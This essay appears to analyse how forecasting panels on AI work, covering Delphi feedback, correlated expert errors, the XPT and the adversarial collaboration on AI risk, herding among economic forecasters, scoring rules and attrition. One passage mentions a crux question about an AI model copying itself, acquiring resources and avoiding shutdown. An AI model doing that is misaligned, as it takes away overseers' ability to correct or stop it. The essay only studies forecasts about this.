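Feedback can help when the more accurate panelists are also the more stubborn ones. If this link is weak or absent, a group can converge without getting more accurate, which may explain the Zurich results. The link can also be hard to detect in groups of 12, where one stubborn person with a bad answer can cancel the effect of several good answers.

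The type of summary panelists see may also matter. The first answers in the RAND experiments sometimes differed by a factor of 10,000, and a few enormous guesses can pull the arithmetic mean far above most of the group's answers. If five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400, the mean is 100 and the median is 30. Showing them the mean encourages four of the five to raise their answers, which helps if the truth is 90 and hurts if it's 25. The Zurich groups that saw an average were shown the arithmetic mean, so their result may not apply to a panel that sees medians.

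Holdouts with good answers don't seem to explain all of the improvement at RAND. If the people who changed their answers had only moved toward the mean, a group that started out less accurate than its holdouts could not have become more accurate than them. Yet Dalkey found that the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases before feedback and 125 cases after it. He concluded that the second round drew on some information the group hadn't used in the first, though he couldn't tell from his data how this happened.

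Nobody knows whether experts who keep their forecasts about AI in 2040 or 2050 after seeing the group's answers are more accurate than those who revise. An expert may keep her answer because she has studied the question for years or because she has publicly committed herself to it. The organizers of a panel on AI could compare how much panelists revise with how accurate they were on questions whose outcomes are already known, but someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores may not be accurate about the middle of the century.

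### How many independent opinions does a panel hold?

A large panel may contain fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, even before anyone sees the group's answers. AI experts read many of the same papers and use the same systems, so their errors are likely to be similar. The correlation of their errors, *r*, is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

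If *n* people are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, then the error of their mean has variance

*σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n*

With *m* independent people, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

For 100 panelists and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. The mean of all 100 forecasts is only as accurate as the mean of three or four forecasts with independent errors. If each forecast has a typical error of 10 points, the mean has a typical error of about 5.5 points, compared with 1 point if the errors were independent.

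| Correlation of errors | 10 panelists | 100 panelists | 1,000 panelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 panelists to 100 adds little more than half an independent opinion, and from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. To learn more, the organisers would need people whose errors differ from those of existing members, perhaps because they work in another field or rely on different evidence.

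Feedback makes panelists' errors more similar, which lowers the effective number but isn't necessarily harmful. If the ten independent panelists from the earlier example all move halfway toward their mean, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to about 0.23, and the effective number falls from 10 to about 3.3. The group's mean doesn't change and still has a typical error of 3.2 points. The effective number falls because each answer now contains part of everyone else's.

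A margin of error calculated from the final answers as if they were independent can be too small. The standard method divides the spread of the answers by the square root of the number of people. Before feedback, this gives 10/√10, or about 3.2 points, which is correct. After feedback, it gives 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, half the true figure. Dalkey found a similar problem in his students' answers, where the same spread went with a larger group error in the second round than in the first. The spread of the first-round answers is therefore a better starting point for judging a Delphi panel's uncertainty, though it leaves out any error the whole panel shares.

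### When convergence is evidence

Convergence is good evidence that a forecast has improved when panelists have learned relevant facts from one another. In the invented panel at the start, the people who moved from 2033 and 2035 could cite the regulator as their reason, and anyone could check whether the milestone needed approval. If panelists can say only that they moved because they were far from the median, the narrower range gives outsiders little reason to trust the forecast more. The forecast may still be good, though, if the first-round median was.

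Organisers can look for signs that panelists are pooling information, rather than merely imitating each other, by dividing a panel into separate groups. Suppose they split 100 experts at random into four groups of 25 and show each group only its own answers. Before feedback, the four medians are 2034, 2036, 2039 and 2041. If people merely imitate those around them, each group will converge on its own median, and the four medians will stay about as far apart. If people pool what they know, the medians should move closer together, even though no group has seen another's answers. In the earlier inflation example, people who combined enough private clues would all have reached the correct forecast of 3%, whichever group they were in.

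A fifth group that answers twice without feedback would show how much answers change through rethinking alone. The organisers should also keep everyone's first answers, because they can't recover independent opinions once people have seen the group's. If a panel publishes its results between waves, only forecasts from the first wave and from new recruits who haven't read the earlier results are certain to be free of the group's influence.

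Even if all four groups ended up at 2037, they could all be making the same mistake. Each group might include people who were impressed by the same demonstration or trusted the same flawed benchmark, and exchanging views would then spread the mistake and make everyone more confident in it. Splitting the panel can reveal imitation within the groups, but an error that all the experts started with will show up only when someone with different evidence joins or the outcome is known.

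## Did debate bring experts and superforecasters together on AI risk?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and superforecasters four months to argue about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people who were very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The AI experts' median forecast of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and eight times theirs at the end.

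### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI and the rest on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, calls the experts a convenience sample in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters declined Karger's invitation because they thought the experts were wrong. He also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part.

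Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the typical effort at dozens of hours.

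The organisers paid participants for persuasion, based on teammates' votes for the most useful comments and explanations. They also set aside bonuses for 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of short-run forecasts. Hardly anyone would work harder for a small payment due in 2100, so on the long-run questions participants gave their own forecasts without any reward for accuracy, then earned money for correctly predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, paying people to predict superforecasters' answers to short-run questions worked about as well as paying them for accuracy, and both worked better than paying for neither. The institute's headline figures on extinction are the unrewarded forecasts.

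### How much did the gap shrink?

These are the medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Last stage | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8 |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the superforecasters didn't contribute to this, because their median fell further below the experts' starting median. A proportional drop in everyone's forecasts would also narrow the gap in points. If the experts' median had fallen by 24%, as the superforecasters' did, the gap would have shrunk to 4.2 points without either group persuading the other. That would account for nearly half of the narrowing. Karger suggests one possible cause of such a drop, that people were paying more attention to AI safety in the news at the time.

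The experts' concession looks more ordinary on a ratio scale. Their move from 6% to 3% covered 28% of the distance to the superforecasters' first answer, close to the 30% that people typically move toward an adviser in experiments. The superforecasters moved away from the experts by 11% of that distance.

The two groups also ended far apart on a less severe outcome, AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The AI experts' final median probability was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2%.

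Some of the fall in the experts' median may have come from dropouts. By the end, 51% of the experts had left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, only about 16 of the 32 remained, and the median of a group that small could halve without anyone revising their forecast. For example, if 11 of the 16 who left came from the more worried half, the remaining panel would have 11 people from the less worried half and 5 from the more worried half, so the new median would lie well inside the old lower half. Karger thinks that most of the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway, but their leaving could still have moved the median. Comparing the first and last forecasts of only the experts who stayed would show how much of the fall came from revisions.

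Karger himself considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, though less so for the final forecasts. He also distrusts the statistical significance of the convergence. The usual test gives a p-value below 0.05, but it treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had spent months in teams.

Skipped questions made the short-run forecasts even harder to compare. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk and a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. Too few people answered the shorter-run questions both early and late for the institute to measure convergence on them. Karger would now ask fewer questions. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute surveyed experts instead of keeping them in discussion for four months. Its AI panel, LEAP, also leaves out debate.

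### How firm are such small numbers?

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public how likely human extinction from AI was by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. Their median dropped to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. This was a far larger change than the AI experts made over four months of debate.

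Anchoring on the numbers in the list may explain much of this. When the organisers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that was left. They may have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to fit. Nobody has tried this on the experts or superforecasters. Many of the experts had thought about these probabilities before, and superforecasters are used to odds, so both groups' answers would probably move less. Even so, the change from 0.5% to 0.38% is too small to be good evidence of what the superforecasters learned.

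### A second attempt, on AI alone

Critics of the tournament said that participants had too many subjects to cover and engaged too little with one another. Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Participants later recalled that effort had faded by the time the two groups met, and that posting was optional by then.

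In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and their colleagues tried again with 22 people, this time only on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all from the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

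The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their revisions had nothing to do with arguments they heard during the project.

The organisers also asked both sides to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' forecast from about 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of it happening. By the martingale property, the absence of such a finding should lower their forecast from 0.1% to about 0.09%, so they expected to hold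 nearly the same view in 2030. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding.

The Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the best cruxes to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides. The sides mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. A war between major powers by 2030 would also change the concerned group's forecasts considerably. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities.

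These figures cover one crux at a time. Several surprises in the same direction might move people much further, but the organisers couldn't ask about every combination of 30 questions. The sceptics might also change their minds more than they expect.

### Why did so little change?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by Robert Aumann that rational people who start with the same prior beliefs must hold identical probabilities if each one's current probability is common knowledge among them. The lack of agreement would be strange under those conditions, but the paper points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful, and in these debates it seems plainly false.

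People who start from different probabilities can agree completely about the evidence and still end up far apart. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and a sceptic at 0.1%, or 1 to 999. Both then learn something they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by ten. The concerned participant rises to 77% and the sceptic to 1%. The gap between them triples, although neither has made a mistake. They will converge only if one side knows relevant facts that the other lacks, or if the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm both starting points.

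Months of discussion should have exposed any such facts. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration could summarise the other's arguments well, although a reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Ignorance of the arguments therefore seems a weak explanation for these sceptics' views, though it may matter more elsewhere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least worried. But people who find those ideas convincing are more likely to study them, and the median sceptic in the collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk near one in a thousand.

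Different background views explain the disagreement better. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. In the XPT, people who gave high chances to one kind of catastrophe tended to give high chances to the others, which suggests that forecasters disagreed about how fragile the world is. This isn't conclusive, because someone who expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build also has reason to worry about both AI and biological catastrophes.

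Experts and superforecasters did agree on some questions. Both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, for which the historical record provides a base rate. Their median dates for AI becoming advanced by the tournament's definition were also fairly close, at 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. But the AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. They seem to disagree less about what AI will be able to do than about how quickly it would change the world. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in podcast debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under that scheme, much of the XPT's disagreement would be causal.

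Anchoring is harder to judge. The institute describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on slow change, but assuming from history that change is slow is different from sticking to one's own earlier forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no outcome was likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Someone who thinks others already agree with her has less reason to reconsider. However, people who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run. The overestimates are better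 evidence of bias, but they concern only the side that was worried about AI.

Agreement was harder because the forecasts looked so far ahead. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration thought that AI would probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. That question included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, so it isn't a direct extension of the one about 2100. But much of the disagreement is about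 timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Events up to 2030 could roughly match what both sides expected.

Debate doesn't always bring people closer together, even when they can run experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

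### The first answers arrive

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

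| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But the rapid improvement of language models caused all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

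One reader of the adversarial collaboration had claimed that an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. The AI results weaken that inference, though they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. The superforecasters earned their record on geopolitical questions, and it didn't carry over to forecasts of AI benchmarks.

The correlations between participants' short-run scores and their long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero, so individual accuracy also gave outsiders no reason to prefer one side. But this was a weak test. Karger found that the median short-run forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried hardly differed, and people who give the same forecasts get the same scores whatever happens. A combined score can also hide differences between subjects. For example,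 someone who expected all technology to advance quickly would have gained points on mathematics and lost them on hydrogen.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also beat the typical participant. They did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so their success doesn't justify repeating an old forecast about AI. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, by about one standard deviation. If debate doesn't change the median, it may therefore preserve the panel's most useful forecast.

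More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Did anyone herd?

The superforecasters spent months alongside AI specialists whose forecasts were many times higher, yet their own median fell. They are a clear exception to the idea that people drift toward any forecast they see. Dalkey's students, by contrast, moved toward a median that had little authority beyond being their group's.

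The different settings may explain this. Each of Dalkey's students saw one median, and anyone far from it was an outlier. In the XPT, a superforecaster at 0.4% had just spent weeks in a team of people with similar views, who were still there to back them up when the experts joined, so there was no single consensus to move toward. An AI panel that publishes one median for everybody is more like Dalkey's experiment, so the superforecasters' resistance is weak evidence that its members would resist moving toward the median.

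Herding may partly explain why the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, since they moved about as far as people usually do after taking advice. The drop could equally reflect learning, news or experts leaving the panel, and the medians alone can't show which. Nor can they reveal herding within each group. For example, superforecasters at 0.05% and 3% could both have moved toward 0.4% without changing the group's median.

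The adversarial collaboration showed a hint of herding. For both sides, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following well-informed peers can be sensible, but if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's view can stay the same even when many members have private doubts.

The institute could test the XPT for imitation in the same way as a Delphi panel split into groups, because participants spent the second stage in separate teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. It could check whether the superforecaster teams' medians moved closer together before the teams saw one another's forecasts.

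## Do forecasters follow the consensus to protect their reputations?

Delphi organisers show panelists the group's answers and ask them to reconsider. Economic forecasters can find the consensus in a newspaper or newsletter before they submit their own forecasts. If employers and clients compare them with their rivals, they may have a reason to stay close to the consensus or to stand apart from it. In most tests that account for the information forecasters share, their forecasts are too far from the consensus.

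### Wrong together and wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy one another and ignore their own information. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while less able managers each receive unrelated noise. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the result as sharing the blame.

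Suppose two economists, Mara and Nils, each say whether there will be a recession next year, which is as likely as not. Each has an even chance of being able, and neither knows which kind they are. An able economist reads the signs correctly 80% of the time, and two able economists always read them the same way. The other kind might as well toss a coin. When the year is over, an employer who believes that both reported honestly can work out how likely it is that Nils is able:

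| How Nils did | Chance that he is able |
|---|---|
| Right together with Mara | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong together with Mara | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

His reputation suffers little if he and Mara are both wrong, because the same signs would have misled two able economists. He also gains less from being right alone than from being right with her, because able economists agree with each other.

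Now suppose Mara goes first and forecasts a recession, but Nils's own reading points to no recession. The two readings cancel out, so he thinks a recession is as likely as not. If he reports his own reading, he will be either right alone or wrong alone, and on average the employer will put the chance that he is an able forecaster at 33%. If he copies Mara and the employer takes the forecast as his own, the average is 56%. An employer who realises that he would copy her whatever he saw will learn nothing from his forecast and leave the figure at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%. He therefore copies her, and his forecast doesn't reflect his own reading.

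This pressure exists even if nobody can check the outcome. An employer who knew only whether the two economists agreed would put the chance that Nils is able at 60% if they did and 33% if they didn't. Similarly, colleagues can compare forecasts about AI in 2050 with one another long before they can check them against the facts.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able people to make similar errors. In a comment with the same title, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that this is true only in special cases, such as when both outcomes are equally likely at the start. Suppose able economists read the signs independently, but the chance of a recession starts at 60%. If Mara's and Nils's readings cancel out, Nils is back at 60%, so he will forecast a recession if he wants to look right. If enough forecasters answer in turn, one of them is certain to start copying.

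An economist who cared only about accuracy would make the same choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding, in which people copy earlier choices because those choices carry more information than their own evidence. It is a form of learning, but it also hides what later forecasters know, especially when the question is yes-or-no. If the economists had given honest probabilities, Mara would have said 74% and Nils 60%, and readers could have seen that his evidence pointed the other way.

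### A prize for the best forecast

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, described an incentive to differ from the consensus. Business newspapers profile the previous year's most accurate forecaster, and the publisher of the Blue Chip survey holds an annual dinner in the winner's honour. Reporters rarely draw attention to the least accurate. In the paper's model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on the probabilities, but only those who predict the outcome correctly get publicity, which they have to share.

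Suppose 20 forecasters compete for publicity worth $10,000. If all of them forecast the most likely growth rate, 3%, they have a 40% chance of sharing it, so each can expect $200. One who switches to 1% has only a 10% chance of being right, but she wouldn't have to share, so she can expect $1,000. People keep switching until every forecast is worth the same:

| Growth | Probability | Number who forecast it | Expected value for each |
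|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2 | $500 |
| 2% | 20% | 4 | $500 |
| 3% | 40% | 8 | $500 |
| 4% | 20% | 4 | $500 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | $500 |

The survey's readers would see wide disagreement among people who hold identical beliefs. The mean would still be 3%, as it would if everyone had been honest. If employers also penalise large errors, the forecasts would cluster more tightly around the middle, and the mean would remain correct as long as the probabilities are symmetrical. They usually aren't for AI milestones, because a milestone can be much later than expected but not much earlier. Fewer people would then risk naming distant dates, and in this model the mean date would be too early.

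Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from the Blue Chip survey between 1976 and 1995. Industrial companies, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed by 0.82 points. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Firms that departed from the consensus may have been seeking publicity, but they may also have been overconfident, as the economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann have suggested.

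### A test that allows for shared evidence

Forecasters can make similar forecasts and similar errors without herding, because they read the same data and face the same surprises. The *Wall Street Journal* has published forecasts by named economists since 1981. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) reports that in about half of the newspaper's surveys, most of the errors in predicting short-term interest rates had the same sign. A surprise after the deadline could cause this even if no forecaster had seen anyone else's answer.

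Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that allows for shared information and shared surprises. It works as follows:

1. Record whether each forecast was above or below the consensus at the time.
2. Among the forecasts above the consensus, find the share for which the outcome was below the forecast.
3. Among those below the consensus, find the share for which the outcome was above the forecast.
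4. Average the two shares, leaving out any forecasts that were exactly right.

Suppose the consensus is that the best AI system will score 50 on some test next year. A panelist's own median estimate is 60, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she reports 60, the score has a 50% chance of falling below her forecast. If she herds and reports 55, the chance is 31%, and if she exaggerates and reports 65, it is 69%. Honest forecasts would therefore produce an average near one half. A lower average suggests herding, and a higher one suggests anti-herding, which means moving one's answer away from the group's.

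Averaging the two sides removes most of the effect of a shared surprise. Suppose AI progress is unexpectedly fast and every forecast is honest. The scores may fall below only 30% of the high forecasts, but they will be above about 70% of the low ones, so the average is still 50%.

The result doesn't show anyone's motive, though. A panelist who sincerely trusts her own evidence too much will also score above one half. So will one who makes random errors, because accidentally answering ten points too high can put her above both the consensus and the outcome. Anchoring can have the opposite effect. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, point out that analysts who barely adjust the last reported figure can appear to herd.

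The test also requires forecasts of a quantity or a date, and the outcomes must be known. It doesn't work for the probability of a yes-or-no event, because the outcome is either 0% or 100%, and an honest forecast of 70% should turn out too low 70% of the time. An AI panel could instead collect many forecasts above the consensus and compare their average with how often the events happened. If those forecasts averaged 70% but only 60% of the events happened, they were too high.

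### What the tests have found

Stock analysts mostly exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Bernhardt and colleagues found strong anti-herding in forecasts of American companies' earnings between 1989 and 2001. Naujoks and colleagues applied the test to forecasts for German companies from 1994 to 2005 and got a result of about 0.6. If the analysts' uncertainty followed a bell curve, their forecasts were typically about a quarter of a standard deviation further from the consensus than honest forecasts would have been. They exaggerated more when more analysts followed the same company, as one would expect if they were competing for attention. They exaggerated even during the technology bubble around 2000, when many people accused them of herding.

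*Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers* estimates that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. If an analyst's information justified a forecast one cent above the consensus, the analyst would announce a forecast about 2.4 cents above it.

Studies disagree about whether analysts herd. *Do financial analysts herd?* uses a test based on how the spread of forecasts changes with the number of forecasters, and reports strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices reacted more strongly when a new buy or sell recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved closer. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and so take dissent more seriously. Part of the disagreement between studies may arise because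 recommendations have only a few possible values, so analysts can't express a small difference of opinion as they can in an earnings forecast.

Forecasters of the wider economy also seem to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Laster and colleagues describe Ehrbeck and Waldmann's study of forecasts of American interest rates. For every 0.1 points that a forecaster went above the previous month's consensus, the forecast was on average a further 0.056 to 0.079 points too high, so more than half of the typical departure was unwarranted.

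Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied the Bernhardt test to forecasts of nine currencies between 1995 and 2024. About 77% of forecasters scored above one half, compared with the 50% expected by chance if all were honest and accurate about their own uncertainty. But in a second check, which looked at whether forecasters above the consensus later lowered their forecasts, nearly nine in ten seemed to herd. When this check used an older consensus, which forecasters were more likely to have seen, fewer than half seemed to herd.

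Regression to the mean can explain much of this apparent herding, as in the earlier example of a panel questioned twice in one week. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that the forecasters differed mainly because they held separate views and made random errors, and that some may have exaggerated to attract clients.

### Forecasts with names attached

Mitchell and Pearce examined the *Wall Street Journal* panel's forecasts from 1982 to 2002. Economists whose firms were named after them strayed further from the average than other economists did, by 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points on interest rates and about 1.7 yen on the dollar's exchange rate. Bank economists stayed closer to the average. This fits the publicity model, since economists whose firms carry their names have the most to gain from being right when everyone else is wrong.

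But when Mitchell and Pearce allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. Economists only occasionally moved from one type to another. The data therefore can't show whether owning a firm makes people bolder or whether bolder people are more likely to start one. The data also don't show what the economists privately believed, so calling the extreme forecasts deliberate is an inference.

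Theories also disagree about how caution should change over a career. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* argues that a high reputation makes people less likely to herd, because it protects them if they are wrong. Naujoks and colleagues describe a model in which junior managers exaggerate to look talented and become cautious once they are established. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, ten years of participation brought an economist about 0.04 points closer to the average interest-rate forecast. The economist Owen Lamont had found the opposite in *Business Week*'s annual survey, where forecasters moved further from the average as they gained experience. This evidence gives organisers of an AI panel no good reason to expect either senior or junior members to follow the consensus more.

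### Would anonymity help?

A forecast can't directly help or harm a forecaster's reputation if employers and the public can't tell who gave it. The European Central Bank publishes the names of its panelists and their institutions but doesn't reveal who gave which answer, so members can get credit for taking part without having their forecasts publicly attributed to them.

None of these studies compares named and anonymous answers from the same people. Comparing separate surveys is a poor substitute, because they recruit different forecasters and ask different questions. Publicity isn't the whole explanation, though, because Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters in the anonymous American SPF also overreacted on many questions. Some may have been overconfident, and others may have sent the survey the same numbers they had already given their clients. An AI expert who has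 announced a date for human-level AI on a podcast may likewise feel committed to it when answering anonymously.

Anonymity may also make forecasters less careful. Mitchell and Pearce chose the *Wall Street Journal* panel partly because printing economists' names presumably encourages them to think carefully. An AI panel could measure both effects by telling a random half of its members that it will publish their names beside their answers to certain questions. If the named half gave answers closer to the last published median than the other half did, a likely reason would be fear of being wrong when most others were right. If the named half's answers were more spread out, they might be seeking attention. On questions with known outcomes, the organisers could also compare the two halves' accuracy.

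### Paying for honest answers

Organisers can reward accuracy in a way that makes honesty the best strategy. A scoring rule is proper if a person can expect the best score by reporting what she really believes. The simplest example for a yes-or-no event is the squared error. If her true probability is *b* and she reports *r*, her expected penalty is

*b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²*

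She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports *b*. The absolute error looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. These are the expected penalties for someone who believes an event has a 70% chance:

| Report | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When forecasters give the probability of an event, scoring them by absolute error rewards them for claiming to be certain. For a quantity or a date, absolute error rewards them for reporting their median, and squared error for reporting their mean. Telling panelists which rule applies therefore also tells them whether to report their median or their mean.

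A large prize for the best score can push forecasters away from the consensus even when they agree with it. Suppose ten panelists all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the smallest squared error wins a single prize, with ties sharing it. If everyone says 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one panelist says 71% instead, she has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize, because she wins if the event happens. The others have the same incentive to move, and the competition can end with seven people saying 100% and three saying 0%, when nobody can gain by changing only her own answer. The mean is still 70%, but the median is 100%, and most AI panels publish medians.

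Ranking people over many questions should weaken the temptation to stand out from the consensus, but someone whose answers are close to everyone else's will still rarely come first. Organisers can avoid the contest by paying each panelist according to her own score. To offer large prizes, they can hold a separate draw for each panelist, with a chance of winning that rises in proportion to her own score and doesn't depend on anyone else's. Publishing a list of the best forecasters would bring back the contest even without prize money.

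In the publicity model, a forecaster's answers depend on how much she gains from accuracy compared with attention. A $100 bonus is unlikely to outweigh a newspaper profile or a colleague's good opinion, so a panel that pays for accuracy, as LEAP partly does, still has reason to keep individual answers anonymous. Organisers can't score answers to questions about 2050 for decades, so anonymity may be the only one of these protections they can offer now.

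## Who leaves a panel, and how far can that move the average?

A forecaster who dislikes disagreeing with the consensus can move toward it or stop answering. Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance that AI passes some milestone by 2035. Seventy say 30% and thirty say 10%, so the mean is 24%. Before the next wave, 20 of those who said 10% leave, and everyone else repeats their old answer. The mean rises to 27.5%, although nobody has revised a forecast. The panel also seems to agree more, because the standard deviation of the answers falls from 9.2 points to 6.6.

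### Stayers, leavers and joiners

An analyst who has the individual answers can split any change in the mean into three parts:

*change in the mean = stayers' average revision*
*+ share who left × (stayers' old mean − leavers' old mean)*
*+ share who are new × (joiners' mean − stayers' new mean)*

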